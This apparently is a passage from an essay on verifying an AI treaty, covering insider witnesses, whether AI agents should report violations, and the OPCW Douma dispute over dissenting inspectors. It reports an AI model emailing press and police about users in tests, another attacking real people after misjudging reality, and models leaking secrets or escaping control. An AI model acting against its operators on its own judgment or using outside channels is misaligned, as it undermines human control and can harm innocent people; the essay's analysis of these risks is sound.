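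A larger project can tell most of its staff very little. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people worked at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the United States enriched uranium, and most of them learned the purpose of their work only after the bombing of Hiroshima. Technicians at a secret data centre could likewise replace chips and repair cooling pumps without knowing what the chips were computing. This secrecy slows the project, because engineers who cannot compare notes take longer to find out why a training run is failing. Inspectors can also use what partly informed staff tell them. A technician who says that 200 chips failed last month in a hall declared as empty has revealed a violation without knowing it.

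AI will reduce the number of human witnesses further. If AI agents took over nine-tenths of the work on a 200-person project, leaving 20 people, and each person had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would fall from 87 to 18 per cent. Automation will have less effect on a hidden data centre, which still needs builders, electricians and suppliers, than on forbidden research at a declared site, which may soon need only a handful of people.

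AI agents usually leave a written record of their instructions, the code they run and the messages they exchange, whereas human researchers can plan an experiment in conversation and write nothing down. If a treaty required developers to keep those records in logs they could not alter, inspectors could recover some of the evidence they would once have got from people, but only at sites they know about.

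### Should AI systems report violations?

Some people would have AI systems report violations too. An AI agent working on a secret training run might see more of the project than any one engineer, and it has no family for anyone to threaten. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had done something similar in tests. When given suitable tools and told to act boldly, it would sometimes email the press and law enforcement about serious wrongdoing by its users.

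The test also illustrates the risk, because a model often cannot check whether what it reads is true. An outsider could plant forged documents to make it accuse an innocent developer. A model that suspects a test may ignore a real violation as part of the exercise, or report an imaginary one. Misjudging what is real can cause serious harm, as when Mythos 5 attacked real people after wrongly deciding that they were not real. Even rare mistakes would add up, because agents carry out so many tasks.

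A secure laboratory also tries to stop its models from sending information outside. If a model had a channel for contacting inspectors, a thief, or a model that had escaped its developer's control, could use it to move secrets. Training a model to act against its operators whenever it thinks they are doing wrong would also conflict with the human control that many safety rules are meant to preserve.

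A narrower version is easier to defend. The treaty could require AI agents at declared sites to flag work that appears to break a specific rule, such as a training run larger than the one declared. The agents would record each flag in a sealed log and contact nobody. Inspectors would read the log at their next visit and check its entries against other records. Developers would know about the arrangement in advance, and inspectors could test it with staged violations.

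This could catch a company hiding something from its own government, or a team hiding something from its company. It would do little against a state, which could train the behaviour out of its models or use older models that lack it. Models should therefore be an extra source of leads at declared sites, and nobody should count on them to expose a secret national project.

### When inspectors dispute their own agency's findings

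Insiders at an inspection body may also believe it is hiding something. The OPCW's investigation in Douma, a town near Damascus, led to the best-known dispute of this kind. Many of the detailed accounts of it come from people who have taken sides.

More than 40 people died in Douma in April 2018 in what the United States, Britain and France called a chemical attack by the Syrian government. The three countries bombed Syria a week later. In March 2019 the OPCW's fact-finding mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. The mission had no mandate to say who was responsible.

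Two OPCW employees disagreed with how the mission had reached its conclusion. One of them, Ian Henderson, studied two gas cylinders found at the scene and thought they were more likely to have been placed by hand than to have fallen from the air, which would suggest that rebels had staged the attack. The OPCW considered this a question of who was responsible for the attack and told him to give his study to a separate team. The study appeared online in May 2019.

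Brendan Whelan, the first draft's main author, objected that the mission's final report left out the views of German military toxicologists. Maté (2026), a journalist who has long supported the dissenters, writes that the toxicologists thought the rapid deaths and heavy foaming at the mouth did not fit chlorine. He also quotes a later legal filing in which the OPCW acknowledges that information from toxicology experts "was not included in the Final Report".

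Whelan (2026) describes trying to raise this with the director-general, Fernando Arias, after leaving the organisation. Whelan wrote in March 2019, then sought a meeting, and in June received a letter with a reminder about the secrecy agreement. When Whelan emailed two former colleagues in August, a senior official told them Arias's instructions were "to not engage with this person". Whelan is a party to the dispute, but says this message comes from evidence the OPCW gave to a tribunal.

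The OPCW had meanwhile opened an inquiry into the leak, described in its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020). Its own deputy director-general led the inquiry with two outside investigators, according to Melono's *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General* (2020). They interviewed 29 witnesses. Henderson declined to take part, and Whelan replied with questions about the procedure.

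The inquiry accused both inspectors of deliberately breaching confidentiality, though it did not find enough evidence that Whelan had leaked Henderson's study. According to Arab News' *Russian denials of Syria chemical attack undermined by inquiry*, it also said that Henderson had not seen all the interviews, laboratory results and expert analyses, and that the mission did most of its work after Whelan left. Arias told member states that the two were "not whistleblowers" and could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. A United Nations document (2020) summarises a statement in which one of the dissenting inspectors also rejected the whistleblower label and asked for the dispute to be resolved through science and engineering.

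In 2023 another OPCW team supported the official finding, blaming at least one Syrian air force helicopter. A toxicologist it consulted found the symptoms broadly consistent with very concentrated chlorine. Maté objects that the toxicologist assessed only selected witness accounts and did not address the foaming seen in videos. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), by a critic of the dissenters, notes that Whelan's own draft had not ruled out a chemical attack.

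In late 2025 a tribunal of the International Labour Organization awarded Whelan €20,000 because the OPCW had not followed due process. The case concerned disciplinary procedure, and the tribunal did not rule on what happened in Douma, although Whelan's supporters called the decision a vindication.

On this evidence, the OPCW was probably right about the attack but handled the disagreement badly. It could have published the toxicologists' view and explained why it reached a different conclusion. Leaving that view out gave Russia and Assad's defenders a real omission to exploit. The Daily Herald reported that the OPCW responded to the leaks by reviewing its rules to reduce the risk of further breaches. Tighter secrecy does not help an inspector who has a serious objection and nowhere to take it.

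Other international bodies offer their staff little more. In 2025 the United Nations Appeals Tribunal held that an employee, Ernest Hunt, had not shown that telling outsiders about possible misconduct at the UN pension fund was a protected activity. In another case, an official told an employee that discussing her complaints with any external body would breach her staff obligations, according to the UN Dispute Tribunal's *Judgment No. UNDT/2023/123* (2023). The World Health Organization's appeal board thought Francesco Zambon, who reported retaliation after the organisation withdrew a report, was probably entitled to whistleblower protection. He still lost his case at the International Labour Organization's tribunal, and Whistleblowing International Network objected to the ruling in its *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon*.

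An AI agency should expect more disputes of this kind, because two competent inspectors can disagree about what a model's test results mean. Its staff rules should let any inspector attach a signed technical objection to a finding. The governing board would see the objection and the majority's reply in confidence, and the agency would at least disclose in the public version that there was a disagreement and what it concerned. If the inspector believed that managers had suppressed evidence, an outside reviewer with access to the whole file should have to answer within a few weeks. Nobody who reports to the director-general should lead an inquiry into a leak that embarrasses the director-general.

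The agency would still need to punish staff who leaked model weights or a whistleblower's name. It would also have to stop governments from abusing the staff's right to object, since a state under investigation might persuade one of its citizens at the agency to dispute every finding. Objections should therefore go to the board with the finding, without delaying the finding.
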